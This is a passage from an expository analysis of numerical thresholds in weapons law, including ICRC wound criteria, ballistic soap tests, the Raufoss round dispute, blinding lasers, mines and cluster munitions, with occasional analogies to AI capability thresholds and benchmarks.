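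The same weapons can produce a death rate in the field above or below the 25 per cent limit, depending on the share of casualties each causes. Suppose, in line with the ICRC's own estimates, that 35 per cent of people hit by rifle bullets die and 20 per cent of those hit by shell fragments do. Suppose also that 4.5 per cent of the casualties who reach hospital die there. If shells cause 80 per cent of the casualties and rifles the rest, about 19 per cent of all casualties die in the field. If rifles cause 80 per cent and shells the rest, about 29 per cent do.

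Another problem is that the records contain no wound grades for people who never reached hospital. Suppose rifles hit 1,000 people and 250 die in the field. If 9.9 per cent of the other 750 have grade 3 wounds, as in the ICRC's hospitals, that is about 74 people. If 40 per cent of the dead also had such wounds, which is only a guess, the total rises to 174, or 17 per cent of everyone hit. The 9.9 per cent baseline would then be far too low for judging a new bullet by laboratory shots, because laboratory tests include shots that would kill a person before they reached a surgeon.

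The opposite error is also possible. People with small wounds may treat themselves or go to a local clinic, which would give the sample too large a share of serious wounds. Hospital records alone can't show which effect is larger.

Coupland dealt with the missing deaths by setting separate limits for the field and the hospital, partly because burns and some other injuries kill days or weeks later. This is reasonable for mortality but doesn't help with wound size. In 1999 the ICRC limited the wound criterion to people who reach hospital alive. That made the comparison fair for weapons already in use, but someone reviewing a new weapon has no hospital patients to compare.

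### Snipers and artillery

Read literally, criterion 2 would condemn sniper rifles. A sniper chooses a target and aims at a vital part of the body, so well over a quarter of the people hit are likely to die in the field. Coupland replied that the sniper's aim is a matter of use, not of the rifle's design.

This works for a sniper who fires an ordinary cartridge from an accurate rifle. Suppose, for example, that the bullet kills 80 per cent of the people it hits in the head, 30 per cent of those it hits in the trunk and 5 per cent of those it hits in a limb.

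| Shooter | Hits to head | Hits to trunk | Hits to limbs | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary infantry | 10% | 40% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Sniper | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

A bullet that hits a given part of the body is equally deadly in both rows. The difference between the rows comes only from where the bullet hits, so it would make no sense to ban the sniper's bullet and allow the infantry's.

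However, the ordinary soldier's 22.5 per cent depends on aim too. The 25 per cent limit in criterion 2 is a raw death rate based on real wars, in which soldiers often fired in a hurry at people who were partly behind cover, so it reflects aim as well as design. To isolate the design, the experts would have had to fix one mix of head, trunk and limb hits and calculate each weapon's death rate for that mix, much as epidemiologists adjust for age when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one.

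Aim also depends partly on a weapon's design. A sniper rifle has a telescopic sight and heavy barrel so that the shooter can hit a chosen spot. If it also had a lock that let it fire only when pointed at a head, the aim would be part of the weapon. McClelland says a reviewer should assess a weapon's normal intended use, which for a sniper rifle includes careful aim.

The stronger defence of the sniper rifle is that armies have a legitimate reason to disable a particular soldier, and that an accurate shot is less likely to hit a civilian. McClelland points out that accuracy serves both military and humanitarian aims. A limit on raw mortality would penalise accuracy. Coupland was right that the criteria should not condemn sniper rifles, but the argument for exempting them depends on military necessity, which criterion 2 left out.

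Ordinary artillery is an easier case. One bad strike can exceed the limits, as the Markale shelling did, but in Coupland's averaged records fragment injuries stayed within the limits on hospital deaths and large wounds. A guided shell could be harder to defend under these limits because shells are deadliest very close to the explosion. One that landed closer to its targets would kill a larger share of the people it hit, even with the same explosive and casing as an older shell.

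### The reliability of the wound grades

McClelland also mentions criticism, based on the project's own data, of the Red Cross wound classification, but doesn't give details. One limitation is that Coupland's table counts only the first wound graded on each patient's record. A person with six fragment wounds therefore contributes one grade, which may not be for the worst wound.

Grading errors could also push an ordinary weapon over the implied limit of 10 per cent, because grade 3 wounds are uncommon. Suppose 8 per cent of a weapon's wounds are truly grade 3, but surgeons miss a fifth of these and wrongly assign 5 per cent of the smaller wounds to grade 3. The recorded share would be 8 × 0.8 + 92 × 0.05, or 11 per cent.

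Coupland defends the system by citing surgeons who applied it to casualties of the Gulf War and the war in Afghanistan. This is evidence that people outside the ICRC found the grades usable, but different surgeons could still grade the same wound differently. The direct test is to have two surgeons grade the same wounds independently and see how often they agree. If they often disagreed, that would be a reason to improve the grades or widen the margin around the limit, not to give up on measuring wounds.

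### Who decides?

The proposal left states to decide whether a weapon was legal and gave the ICRC no veto. Coupland wrote that states are obliged to determine whether a new weapon is legal, and that the project aimed to make this easier. Endorsing the criteria meant recommending that states recognise them. Parks was therefore formally wrong to charge that the ICRC was taking over a decision that belongs to states.

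States had already refused to give outsiders such a role. During the negotiations on Additional Protocol I, some delegates proposed an international committee to assess weapons, but the treaty left the task to each state. McClelland defends that outcome mainly on the ground that a proper review contains details of what a weapon can and cannot do, which no government will give to an international body. This is a convincing argument against a central agency, but it doesn't rule out shared criteria, which national reviewers could apply confidentially.

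Governments did stand to lose some control over how weapons are judged, though. Daoust and colleagues note that one state's finding that a weapon is illegal does not bind other states. Two governments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, often without publishing their reasons. With public numerical criteria, doctors and campaigners could estimate a weapon's effects themselves and announce that it failed the criteria.

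Parks was right that the project would have weakened governments' control over how weapons were judged, although "wrest responsibility" overstates this. Coupland described the project as a tool for public opinion as well as for reviewers, and hoped it would let people object to an abhorrent weapon before an army deployed it. He also wanted states to judge weapons "without legal wrangling about certain technologies". A government lawyer could reasonably conclude that the criteria would shift the burden of proof, and that critics would work from the injury figures while the evidence of military need stayed classified.

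### What survived

Some governments were willing to use the approach without its numerical limits. At a workshop during the 1999 conference, Tim McCormack, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, presented a paper on Australia's approach to integrating the SIrUS Project into its weapons reviews. Daoust and colleagues reproduce questions that Australia's defence lawyers ask about a new weapon, including how it does damage, what injuries it can inflict and which other weapons could serve the same purpose. The questions address much of the same subject matter as the ICRC's 1999 proposal but set no limit on deaths or wound size. A negative answer from the lawyers would normally stop the purchase.

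In December 2003 the next Red Cross and Red Crescent conference agreed by consensus that reviews of new weapons should take health into account, and encouraged states to pay particular attention to weapons whose effects are unfamiliar to medical staff. The ICRC then wrote its 2006 guide to weapons review, with contributions from Coupland and comments from government experts in ten countries. The guide covers most of the SIrUS subjects but leaves out the cut-offs.

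| Subject | 1997 criteria | 1999 proposal | 2006 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Over 25% in the field or 5% in hospital | Inevitable or nearly inevitable in the field, or high in hospital | Likely death rate in the weapon's intended use |
| Wound size | Grade 3 | Grade 3 among those who survive to hospital | Expected size, from wound ballistics |
| Disability and disfigurement | Specific and permanent disability, or specific disfigurement | Specific to the kind of weapon | Specific to the weapon's design |
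| Treatment | None well recognised and proven | None that a well-equipped field hospital could give | For unfamiliar effects, whether a reasonably equipped facility could treat them |
| Military purpose | Not in the criteria | Weighed if a listed effect is present | Weighed against the health factors together |

The guide also departs from the SIrUS Project, which focused only on a weapon's design. The ICRC tells reviewers to consider how an army will use the weapon too, since its effects depend on both. A reviewer therefore has to treat a sniper rifle's high death rate as part of the evidence and justify it by the rifle's military purpose.

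At least one requirement for medical data predates the project. A US Air Force instruction of 1994, which the ICRC cites in the guide, required reviewers to receive information on expected injuries, including medical data where available. The guide's reach was also limited at first. When the ICRC published it, only six states had shared the documents that set up their review procedures, while France and the United Kingdom said they carried out reviews but had not released their instructions.

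The ICRC kept the comparison with ordinary weapons as a trigger for closer review. Its additional questions for unfamiliar weapons also apply to any weapon whose health effects differ in kind or quantity from those of existing lawful ones. An AI developer may similarly use a capability threshold to decide when a model needs further examination. For weapons, the ICRC doesn't specify how large a difference in quantity has to be. If tests suggest that 6 per cent of a new bullet's victims would die in hospital, compared with 4.6 per cent in the old records, the reviewer has to decide whether the difference justifies asking the additional questions.

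## Can a laboratory test stand in for a battlefield injury?

Injury figures for a new bullet usually come from firing it into a block of soap or gelatine, which have nearly the density of soft tissue, and measuring the cavity. Governments have argued since 1899 about how much they can learn from such tests about wounds in soldiers.

### The rule about construction

The Hague Declaration of 29 July 1899 bans bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose hard envelope has cuts in it or leaves part of the core bare. Its target was a British rifle bullet from the Dum-Dum arsenal near Calcutta. Older bullets were soft lead and often spread on impact too, according to Finabel (2026), a European centre for army cooperation. Hausman writes in *Analyst*, a 1997 magazine report on a paper by Parks, that the British went back to expanding bullets because their new jacketed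 ones had failed to stop attackers in the Chitral campaign of 1895.

William Crozier, the American delegate, proposed banning bullets that do more than necessary to put a man immediately out of action. The conference chose to describe the bullet instead, which made the rule easier to apply. An inspector can saw a bullet in half and see whether the jacket covers the core, without deciding how much injury is necessary.

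Part of the case against the British bullet came from experiments at Tübingen. Parks (2010), in *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition*, objects that the Germans fired hunting ammunition from a rifle of a different calibre. If so, the experiments did not test the British bullet. Parks also blames German hostility to Britain's war against the Boers, which Parks says was under way at the time, but the war began more than two months after the date of the declaration.

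A bullet's construction is an unreliable guide to the wound it causes, as Coupland's comparison with faster bullets suggested. Finabel notes that the wound depends on the energy the bullet transfers to the body, not the total it carries. An ordinary jacketed rifle bullet transfers much of its energy when it yaws, or turns sideways, which it tends to do because its centre of gravity lies behind its middle. At high speed, the strain of turning can also break the bullet up.

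A bullet that yaws early can make a very large wound even though its jacket complies with the rule against bullets that deform. *The Swiss draft Protocol on Small-Calibre Weapon Systems* (1995), an article published by the ICRC, quotes a US Army engineer who wrote in 1967 that, because the law prohibited such bullets, designers often thought it best to transfer the most energy through high drag.

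Parks replies that the two kinds of bullet are less alike than this suggests. A hollow-point rifle bullet nearly always starts to expand within an inch of entering the body, at almost any range, whereas a jacketed one does comparable damage only at closer ranges and only if it travels far enough through the body. This weakens the comparison, but it doesn't fix the problem with the 1899 wording. Parks's own 2010 paper describes a test in which American and German versions of the NATO 7.62 mm bullet were fired into gelatine. The American bullet stayed intact, while the German one, which had a thinner jacket, broke up.

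Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, know of no proven violation of the declaration in more than a century. Convenience partly explains this record. According to Parks, armies mostly used jacketed bullets because they fed reliably through machine guns.

### From yaw angles to joules

The argument resumed over the American M16 rifle, which fired a small, fast 5.56 mm bullet in Vietnam. The rifle's manufacturer, Colt, had advertised the bullet's "tumbling action". In 1976 Sweden proposed banning bullets whose average yaw angle exceeded an agreed number of degrees over the first 14 cm of penetration. Measuring the angle directly required expensive high-speed photography or X-rays.

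A UN conference on conventional weapons considered small-calibre weapons between 1978 and 1980. Parks, who negotiated for the United States, says the working group was effectively two Swedes and three Americans, and that it found the M16's wounds no worse than those from other military rifles. In September 1979 the conference adopted a resolution but no binding rule. The resolution encouraged research towards a standard method of assessment, and appealed to governments to take the utmost care to avoid an unnecessary escalation of injuries from small-calibre weapons. Parks later wrote that the conference had adopted no humanitarian recommendations on small arms, but this overlooks the appeal.

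A Swiss draft of August 1994 would have banned small-calibre weapons that, at ranges of 25 metres or more, transfer more than 20 joules per centimetre to the body over the first 15 cm. Testers can measure this transfer fairly easily by firing into soap, which keeps the shape of the largest cavity the bullet opened. Wartime research at Princeton had found that the cavity's volume is proportional to the energy delivered, so testers can measure the cavity section by section and convert the volumes to joules. Gelatine springs back, so they have to film the cavity or study the cracks it leaves.

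The draft excluded shorter ranges because gas from the muzzle makes a bullet wobble for its first 10 to 20 metres. Two identical bullets can hit at slightly different angles, and one may turn much sooner than the other.

Measuring only the first 15 cm of a bullet's path favours bullets that make a long, narrow entry channel. A bullet that turns late may leave an arm or leg, or pass the vital organs, before it opens a large cavity. Beat Kneubuehl, the Swiss specialist whose tests informed the debate, found in a small number of firings that the 7.62 mm NATO bullet travelled 19 cm before it began to deposit energy rapidly, and had deposited 600 joules by 22 cm. A test that stops at 15 cm would miss most of that energy, even though a chest can easily be deep enough to absorb it.

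A one-sentence version of the limit could also be read as applying either to the average energy deposited per centimetre or to each centimetre separately. A bullet that deposits 10 joules in each of the first 12 centimetres and 50 in each of the next 3 deposits 270 joules in total, an average of 18 per centimetre. It would pass under the first reading and fail under the second.

According to Parks, the draft attracted little or no support in 1995, and Switzerland withdrew it. After hosting expert workshops, Switzerland returned in December 2000 with a working paper, *Protocol on Wound Ballistics Regulations for Small Calibre Weapons and Ammunition* (2000). Maresca's *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2002) describes the new proposal as a limit on energy deposit, while Parks describes it as a limit on how soon a bullet yaws. These limits are closely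 related because the large cavity begins when the bullet has turned by about 20 degrees.

### What a block of soap leaves out

Parks thought soap misleading because it stays stretched, while muscle and skin quickly recover. This objection is fair for a thigh but much weaker for organs that don't stretch well. A US Army study of Second World War wounds, which Parks quotes, describes widespread shattering of kidneys, livers and spleens. The same cavity can be a minor injury in one part of the body and fatal in another, so a single measurement from a uniform block of soap can't represent both.

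Soap also contains no bone. Kneubuehl told an ICRC meeting in 1994 that a bullet travelling at 800 metres per second loses only about 30 metres per second when it passes through a thigh bone, but comes out unstable and turns sooner. A bullet that yaws late in soap might therefore yaw early in a leg if it hits bone.

The Army study also found no way to tell whether a wound came from a Japanese or an American rifle. If surgeons can't tell two rifles apart by their wounds, a difference between them in soap tests may not be worth regulating. But the study predates the M16, so it can't show whether wounds from the newer bullets were equally hard to distinguish. The working group of 1978 to 1980 listed other influences on injury, including range, where the bullet strikes, the victim's condition and the delay before treatment. It considered the delay the most important.

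A bullet that scores low because it gives up little energy in its target may go on to hit someone behind, which is why some police and counter-terrorist units use expanding bullets. At the Swiss workshop in 2001, Greenwood argued that extra injury to a combatant isn't unnecessary if the weapon protects civilians better. Parks adds that soldiers have shot the same man ten or more times with British 5.56 mm bullets, which have thick jackets and often pass straight through. If he is right, scoring one shot at a time would understate the injury these bullets cause in combat.

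### Average or worst case?

Parks's most useful objection is that results vary from shot to shot. NATO's 5.56 mm bullets begin to yaw after an average of 11 to 12 cm in soft tissue. About 70 per cent yaw at 12 cm, 15 per cent sooner and 15 per cent later. Parks accused the Swiss of treating the early 15 per cent as the norm, which made an ordinary rifle look unlawful.

Suppose that rifle A's bullets yaw at 8 cm in 15 per cent of shots, at 12 cm in 70 per cent and at 14 cm in the other 15 per cent. The average is 11.7 cm, in line with Parks's figures. Rifle B's bullets all yaw at 10.5 cm.

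| Possible rule | Rifle A | Rifle B |
|---|---|---|
| Average yaw distance of at least 11 cm | Lawful | Unlawful |
| No shot yaws before 10 cm | Unlawful | Lawful |
| At most 10% of shots yaw before 10 cm | Unlawful | Lawful |
| At most 20% of shots yaw before 10 cm | Lawful | Lawful |

Every row uses the same measurements. An average makes sense if the law is concerned with the total injury a rifle causes over a war, but a limit on shots that yaw early makes sense if the concern is what may happen to any one soldier. If a rifle's bullets yaw early in 15 per cent of shots, roughly one victim in seven will be hit by one that does. Parks was right to object if the Swiss presented those shots as typical, but wrong if he was implying that they don't count.

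If a rule allows no shot to yaw early, a rifle's chance of failing also depends on how many shots the tester fires. Rifle A has a 56 per cent chance of failing a 5-shot test and a 96 per cent chance of failing a 20-shot test.

Parks reports that the Swiss at first said their method would not ban any existing military bullet. But Swiss papers later implied that the Russian AK-74's 5.45 mm round would be illegal, and Swiss representatives told the French that the French round would be too.

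### The owner of the range

Switzerland finished an advanced underground firing range at Thun in 1989, just as the Cold War ended and armies began to shrink. The Swiss proposal included an international testing facility there. Parks concluded that the Swiss defence ministry was trying to save the range. In the paper that Hausman reported, he summed up Kneubuehl's part as "buy my patent, and save my job".

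A direct Swiss reply to this charge is hard to find. Switzerland's stated aim was humanitarian. Swissinfo's *Swiss take aim at “dum-dum” bullets* reported before the 2001 review conference that Switzerland would push for a ban on such bullets and tighter controls on cluster bombs. Maresca, an ICRC lawyer, says that some states did not yet know the subject well enough to start drafting, and that the conference endorsed further informal work. According to Parks, the Swiss foreign ministry announced in 2002 that it would stop funding the effort to keep the range open.

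The circumstances make the suspicion reasonable, but they don't prove it. Parks also attributed the German criticism of 1899 and the Swedish criticism of the M16 to political or commercial motives, while representing a government that was defending its own service rifle. Motives don't change the distance at which a bullet yaws, but they are a good reason for more than one country to measure it.

### The Raufoss round

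The most detailed dispute about a test concerned a 12.7 mm bullet developed at Raufoss in Norway. It weighs about 43 grams, far below the minimum weight set in 1868 for exploding projectiles, and contains an incendiary mixture, an explosive and a tungsten core. It is meant to pierce the skin of a helicopter or light vehicle and break up inside. Soldiers can also fire it at people from accurate long-range rifles.

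Both sides accepted that some exploding bullets are illegal. *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) states the customary rule as a ban on the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body. A US Army memorandum of February 1998, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, took a similar view of a bullet that "will explode on impact with the human body". The two sides disagreed over whether the Raufoss round was such a bullet.

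The fullest account of the tests is in the Séminaire de Droit militaire et de Droit de la Guerre's *La prise en compte des contraintes du droit des conflits armés* (2002), the proceedings of a Belgian study day. After seeing a manufacturer's promotional video, the ICRC tested the round at Thun in August 1998. It fired nine shots into soap and reported that five exploded.

Experts from the four manufacturing countries (Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States) rejected the method. According to a 2006 article by Parks, they objected that the ICRC had fired at full speed from 100 metres, although the round was meant for targets at 500 to 1,500 metres. They also objected that it had used unusually long blocks and had not fired an ordinary bullet of the same calibre for comparison. They disputed the word "exploded" as well, because the filling deflagrates, meaning it burns very fast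 without detonating.

The two sides agreed on criteria for a retest, which took place at Thun in September 1999. The testers reduced the speed of some bullets to imitate a shot from 500 metres. The Belgian proceedings give these results for the first block each bullet hit:

| Year of manufacture | Block | Range | Shots | Deflagrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Soap | 500 m (simulated) | 5 | 2 |
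| 1991 | Soap | 500 m (simulated) | 4 | 4 |
| 1994 | Soap | 500 m (simulated) | 4 | 0 |
| 1989 and 1991 | Soap | 100 m | 2 | 2 |
| 1991 | Gelatine | 500 m (simulated) | 1 | 0 |
| 1991 | Gelatine | 100 m | 1 | 0 |

The proceedings give a total of nine for the first three rows, but the rows add up to 13, which fits better with the 18 shots Parks mentions for the whole retest.

According to Parks, the ICRC claimed that half the shots in the two tests had exploded. That figure is correct if every deflagration in the first block counts as an explosion, because there were 5 in 9 shots in the first test and 8 in 17 in the second, or 13 in 26 overall. Parks called the claim "wholly at odds" with the results, and says that no projectile exploded and that the retest refuted the ICRC. The manufacturing states didn't count the deflagrations because they regarded the late ones as harmless and the shots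 at 100 metres as irrelevant.

The accounts disagree about how late the deflagrations occurred. The Belgian account says that at a simulated range of 500 metres they occurred 30 to 40 cm after impact. Parks says they occurred only after the bullet had passed through soap equivalent to three men, and gives the average man's thickness as 30 cm. On the Belgian figures, the bullet would usually have left a man hit from the front before it deflagrated, but not a soldier lying down and facing the shooter. The ICRC argued that ignition anywhere in the first 50 cm could enlarge a wound. It added that the law had no precedent for judging a weapon by range, and that nobody could expect soldiers everywhere to respect a minimum firing distance.

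Differences between production batches may matter more than either side's total. If the batches of 1991 and 1994 were equally sensitive, the chance of all four deflagrations falling in the 1991 batch would be 1 in 70. Parks says that early rounds contained an oversensitive explosive, which the makers replaced in 1997. That would explain some of the failures and suggest that the newer rounds were safer, but the retest included none made after the change.

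The two gelatine shots are weak evidence of safety. A bullet that deflagrates half the time would get through two shots without deflagrating one time in four. The gelatine blocks were also only 40 cm long, so a bullet could have left the block before deflagrating.

Later work didn't settle the matter. Loye, an ICRC adviser, wrote in the Belgian proceedings that rounds had since exploded in tissue simulants behind protective vests at 1,000 metres, and that experts couldn't explain why some exploded and others didn't. In 2004 a researcher at a defence institute in Norway, the country that had developed the round, re-examined the 1999 results and concluded that the supposed deflagrations were only gas from the incendiary in the bullet's nose.

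The technical dispute had a legal one behind it, about how often a bullet could detonate in a human body and still be lawful. The manufacturing states were willing to ban bullets designed to detonate in soft tissue. Vanheusden, a Belgian defence ministry lawyer, argued that the Raufoss round was not designed to do this, and that older ammunition long accepted by armies was more likely than the Raufoss to detonate in a body. The ICRC wanted producers to eliminate any risk of such detonations, but neither side proposed a rate that would count as too high.

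Parks claimed in August 2001 that the ICRC had retreated, but the next month it submitted its report *Ensuring respect for the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration* (2001) to the states preparing the review conference. In December the conference noted the report and invited states to consider it along with "other relevant information". Norway declared the round fully lawful, and Parks says no government disagreed. By 2006 more than two dozen countries had the round.

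### Making a bullet test defensible

A soap test has to predict wounds before it can help decide which rifles are lawful, just as an AI benchmark has to predict what people can do with a model. Researchers could check this by ranking several rifles already in use by their soap-test results, then comparing that ranking with one based on the share of large wounds in hospital records. They would have to compare limb and trunk wounds separately and include the short ranges at which soldiers fight in towns. If the rankings matched only for limb wounds at 100 metres, a legal limit based on soap tests should cover only those conditions.

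The Raufoss retest improved on the ICRC's first attempt because both sides had accepted the method beforehand. But they hadn't agreed which depth, range and production years would decide the result, so they could interpret the same shots differently. An agreed protocol would also have set a maximum deflagration rate and required enough shots to test it. Four shots without a deflagration, like those from the 1994 batch, are compatible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level with a true rate as high as 53 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take 299 shots without a deflagration.

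A second laboratory should then repeat the work. The ICRC's test and the retest both took place at Thun, and ICRC material describes Coupland and Kneubuehl as collaborators of 15 years' standing. Their open collaboration doesn't discredit the results, but it means their agreement is not independent confirmation. Different specialists testing the same bullets sometimes disagreed. Martin Fackler, a US Army surgeon, found no difference in wounding between the original M16 bullet and the SS-109 that NATO adopted in 1980, while the 1995 article on the Swiss draft, drawing on Kneubuehl's figures, called the SS-109 an improvement. Without a shared protocol, it is hard to know whether the disagreement came from the ammunition, the blocks or the way each laboratory measured the result.

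## Which numerical limits did weapons law adopt, and why those?

States never adopted Switzerland's proposed limit on bullets, but they have accepted numerical limits in several other weapons treaties. Most of these limits apply to something much simpler to measure than a wound, such as the weight of a projectile or the number of bomblets in a shell. None fixes how much suffering a military advantage can justify. States had usually already decided which weapons they objected to, and used the number to mark where the ban stopped.

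### The 400-gramme rule

The St Petersburg *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* says its delegates fixed "the technical limits at which the necessities of war ought to yield" to humanity. In practice they set one limit, a weight of 400 grammes, to separate rifle bullets from artillery shells. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) calls the line arbitrary, though there was a reason to have one. An explosive bullet hits one soldier, whom an ordinary bullet would already have put out of action, while a shell can disable several at once. But rifle bullets of the time weighed a few dozen grammes and field artillery shells weighed kilogrammes, so a limit of 200 or 600 grammes would also have separated them.

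The rule was what remained of a wider plan. Prussia had wanted the conference to consider other weapons too, but Britain and France resisted. Britain had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on technology to make up for it. Russia wanted only a partial ban, so it could keep using explosive bullets against ammunition wagons. The delegates chose a total ban below 400 grammes, which meant that nobody had to test how sensitive a bullet was or trust soldiers to use it only against wagons. They also limited the promise to wars among the parties, and it lapsed if a non-party joined the war.

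Manufacturers soon designed guns around the limit. In the late nineteenth century they sold 37 mm quick-firing guns whose shells weighed about a pound (450 grammes), just heavy enough to carry explosive lawfully.

Aircraft did more to weaken the rule. From 1916, British pilots fired explosive and incendiary bullets of rifle calibre at German airships, which were full of hydrogen and hard to bring down with solid bullets. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, notes that draft rules for air warfare in the early 1920s allowed explosive projectiles "by or against aircraft", even for parties to the 1868 declaration. Those rules never became a treaty, but air forces acted as if they had. Armies then wanted small explosive rounds that could pierce a light armoured vehicle and burst inside it. Since the Vietnam War, they have also widely used 40 mm grenades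 fired from launchers. Many of these projectiles weigh less than 400 grammes, and few governments have objected.

A projectile's weight was a good indicator of whether it was meant for one soldier as long as soldiers were the only targets worth shooting at with small projectiles. Many lawyers have since returned to the ban's purpose and read it as covering only explosive bullets meant for people. The legal scholar Tom Ruys, whom Trobec follows, narrows it further to bullets meant for a single enemy. Trobec's theory is that such a bullet was objectionable because it injured a soldier twice, by striking and then by exploding, when either injury would have been enough to disable him. This fits the Russian bullet of 1867 well but doesn't justify the 400-gramme limit, since a 500-gramme shell that struck one soldier would also injure him twice.

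The parties had reserved the right to agree on further rules when someone drew up "a precise proposition" about new inventions. They never used that right to revise the 400-gramme limit, and instead let state practice move away from it. Limits on the computing power used to train AI models could become outdated in the same way.

### How blind is blind?

The last article of the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in October 1995, defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling. It defines serious disability as visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale, measured with both eyes (United Nations, 1995). A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from an eye chart to read what a normally sighted person reads at 200 feet.

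Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, describes how negotiators arrived at the figure. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer for the ICRC, which had campaigned for the ban, but the account is detailed and not always favorable to the result. Austria proposed the World Health Organization's definition of "blindness and low vision", which starts below 20/200. The United States proposed 20/400, the organization's cut-off for blindness alone. The Austrian figure covers more injuries, since someone left with 20/300 vision counts as blinded under it but not under the American one.

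Before the main session, Professor Marshall, a specialist on laser eye injuries brought in by the ICRC, told delegates that acuity, which records how blurred a person's sight is, was the wrong measure. The WHO used it largely because of its work on cataracts, which cloud the whole eye, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. If a laser destroys the centre of the retina, the victim loses acuity altogether and the exact cut-off is irrelevant. The acuity scale also doesn't measure lost field of vision, so a soldier could lose most of their side vision and still read the chart. Marshall and Sir John Wilson, the UN Development Programme's representative, recommended describing how the person functions, without a numerical threshold.

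A few delegations insisted on keeping a number, saying they needed it to establish whether anyone had violated the protocol. One added that its weapons designers needed it too. The conference adopted both the description and the number. It chose the Snellen scale because no other measure had international recognition, and recorded that it might return to the definition later.

The choice of acuity measure has little effect on which lasers are banned, because the protocol covers lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, and a reviewer therefore looks mainly at what the weapon is for. The delegates argued much harder over "specifically" than over the number. France understood the word as "exclusively", which would have allowed any laser with a second use, and Britain preferred "primarily". The final text spells out the American reading, which bans a laser if blinding is one of its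 combat functions. That choice decides the legality of far more lasers than moving the acuity limit from 20/400 to 20/200.

### Detectable and short-lived mines

In May 1996 the same conference finished revising the rules on landmines. Some plastic mines contain so little metal that a detector can easily miss them. The revised protocol's technical annex therefore requires antipersonnel mines to give off a signal, on commonly available detectors, equivalent to that of at least 8 grammes of iron in a single piece, which is a cube about one centimetre across. An inspector can check this by comparing a detector's response to the mine with its response to a piece of iron of that weight. The rule is also cheap to meet, because the annex lets armies attach something detectable to old mines before laying them.

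The annex also limits how long mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may stay dangerous. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up feature, usually a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120. If 10 per cent do fail to destroy themselves and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in only 1 per cent of the remaining mines, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

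These figures suited armies that already had mines meeting them. American scatterable mines destroyed themselves within hours or days, and their batteries died within about 120 days. States with older stocks could put off compliance for up to nine years, and China and Pakistan did so. Mines laid by hand inside a fenced, marked and monitored field don't have to meet the time limits, so protection there depends largely on whether someone maintains the fence. A mine with a dead battery still contains its explosive, and a clearance team can't tell from the outside that it is safe.

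Many governments thought these limits too weak and in 1997 concluded the Ottawa treaty, which bans antipersonnel mines outright and so needs no threshold for iron content or self-destruction time. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, uses the 1996 protocol to argue that regulation can work better than a ban. The argument has some merit, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan accepted the 1996 limits but stayed out of the Ottawa treaty. The limits have also become more important in Europe, because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the Ottawa treaty in 2025 and 2026 but are still parties to the protocol.

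### The 1 per cent that failed in the field

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosive charges, called submunitions, over an area. Some don't explode on landing and then kill people for years afterwards. In 2001 two governments tried to limit the share that fail. In January the US defence secretary, William Cohen, directed that new submunitions reaching full production from the 2005 financial year should work at least 99 per cent of the time. Switzerland proposed a treaty minimum of 98 per cent. Maresca explains that a submunition could meet this through its main fuse and a back-up self-destruct device together.

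Failure rates in the field were far higher than the American target of 1 per cent. Herby and Nuiten (2001), in *Explosive remnants of war*, report that NATO acknowledged dropping 1,392 cluster bombs containing some 290,000 submunitions on Kosovo in 1999, and put the failure rate at 10 per cent. At that rate, about 29,000 submunitions would have been left unexploded, compared with 2,900 at the target rate. Other estimates ranged from 3 to 26 per cent for a single canister and averaged 10 to 15. In incidents the ICRC recorded in the year after the war, submunitions killed or injured 102 people, as many as antipersonnel mines did. Submunition victims were about five times as likely as mine victims to be under 14, perhaps because the submunitions were brightly coloured and lay on the surface.

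Submunitions fail more often in use than in tests partly because of where they land. Designers usually build the fuse to work on a hard surface, but much of the world's ground is muddy or covered in vegetation. If 1 per cent fail on hard ground and 15 per cent on soft, and 40 per cent of them land on soft ground, the overall rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 15, or 6.6 per cent. Testing more of them on a hard range would give a more precise estimate of the 1 per cent rate, but not of the overall rate.

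The ICRC's *Excerpts from the Report of the Expert Meeting* (2007) list further causes. Some munitions used in recent wars were over 30 years old, and their parts had aged unpredictably. Crews under stress also make mistakes that don't occur in trials. The most damaging evidence concerned the Israeli M85, a bomblet with a well-designed self-destruct device. In Lebanon in 2006, it failed less often than similar bomblets without the device, but substantially more often than in its tests. Manufacturers at the meeting spoke of "non-hazardous duds". Excluding these from the count could have lowered the reported failure rates considerably, but most participants thought the term misleading because a curious child can set off some of these duds.

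The Pentagon kept its 1 per cent limit. In June 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 American forces should use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. The limit applied across the range of environments in which the weapons were meant to operate, which was an improvement on a figure from a test range. But the replacements weren't ready in time, and because the department had set the limit itself, it could postpone it. In November 2017 it dropped the deadline and let commanders approve the older weapons until it had enough new ones. New purchases still had to meet the 1 per cent limit or have advanced features to reduce the danger from duds. In July 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells that it said had a failure rate of no more than 2.35 per cent, over twice its own limit.

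### Counting submunitions instead

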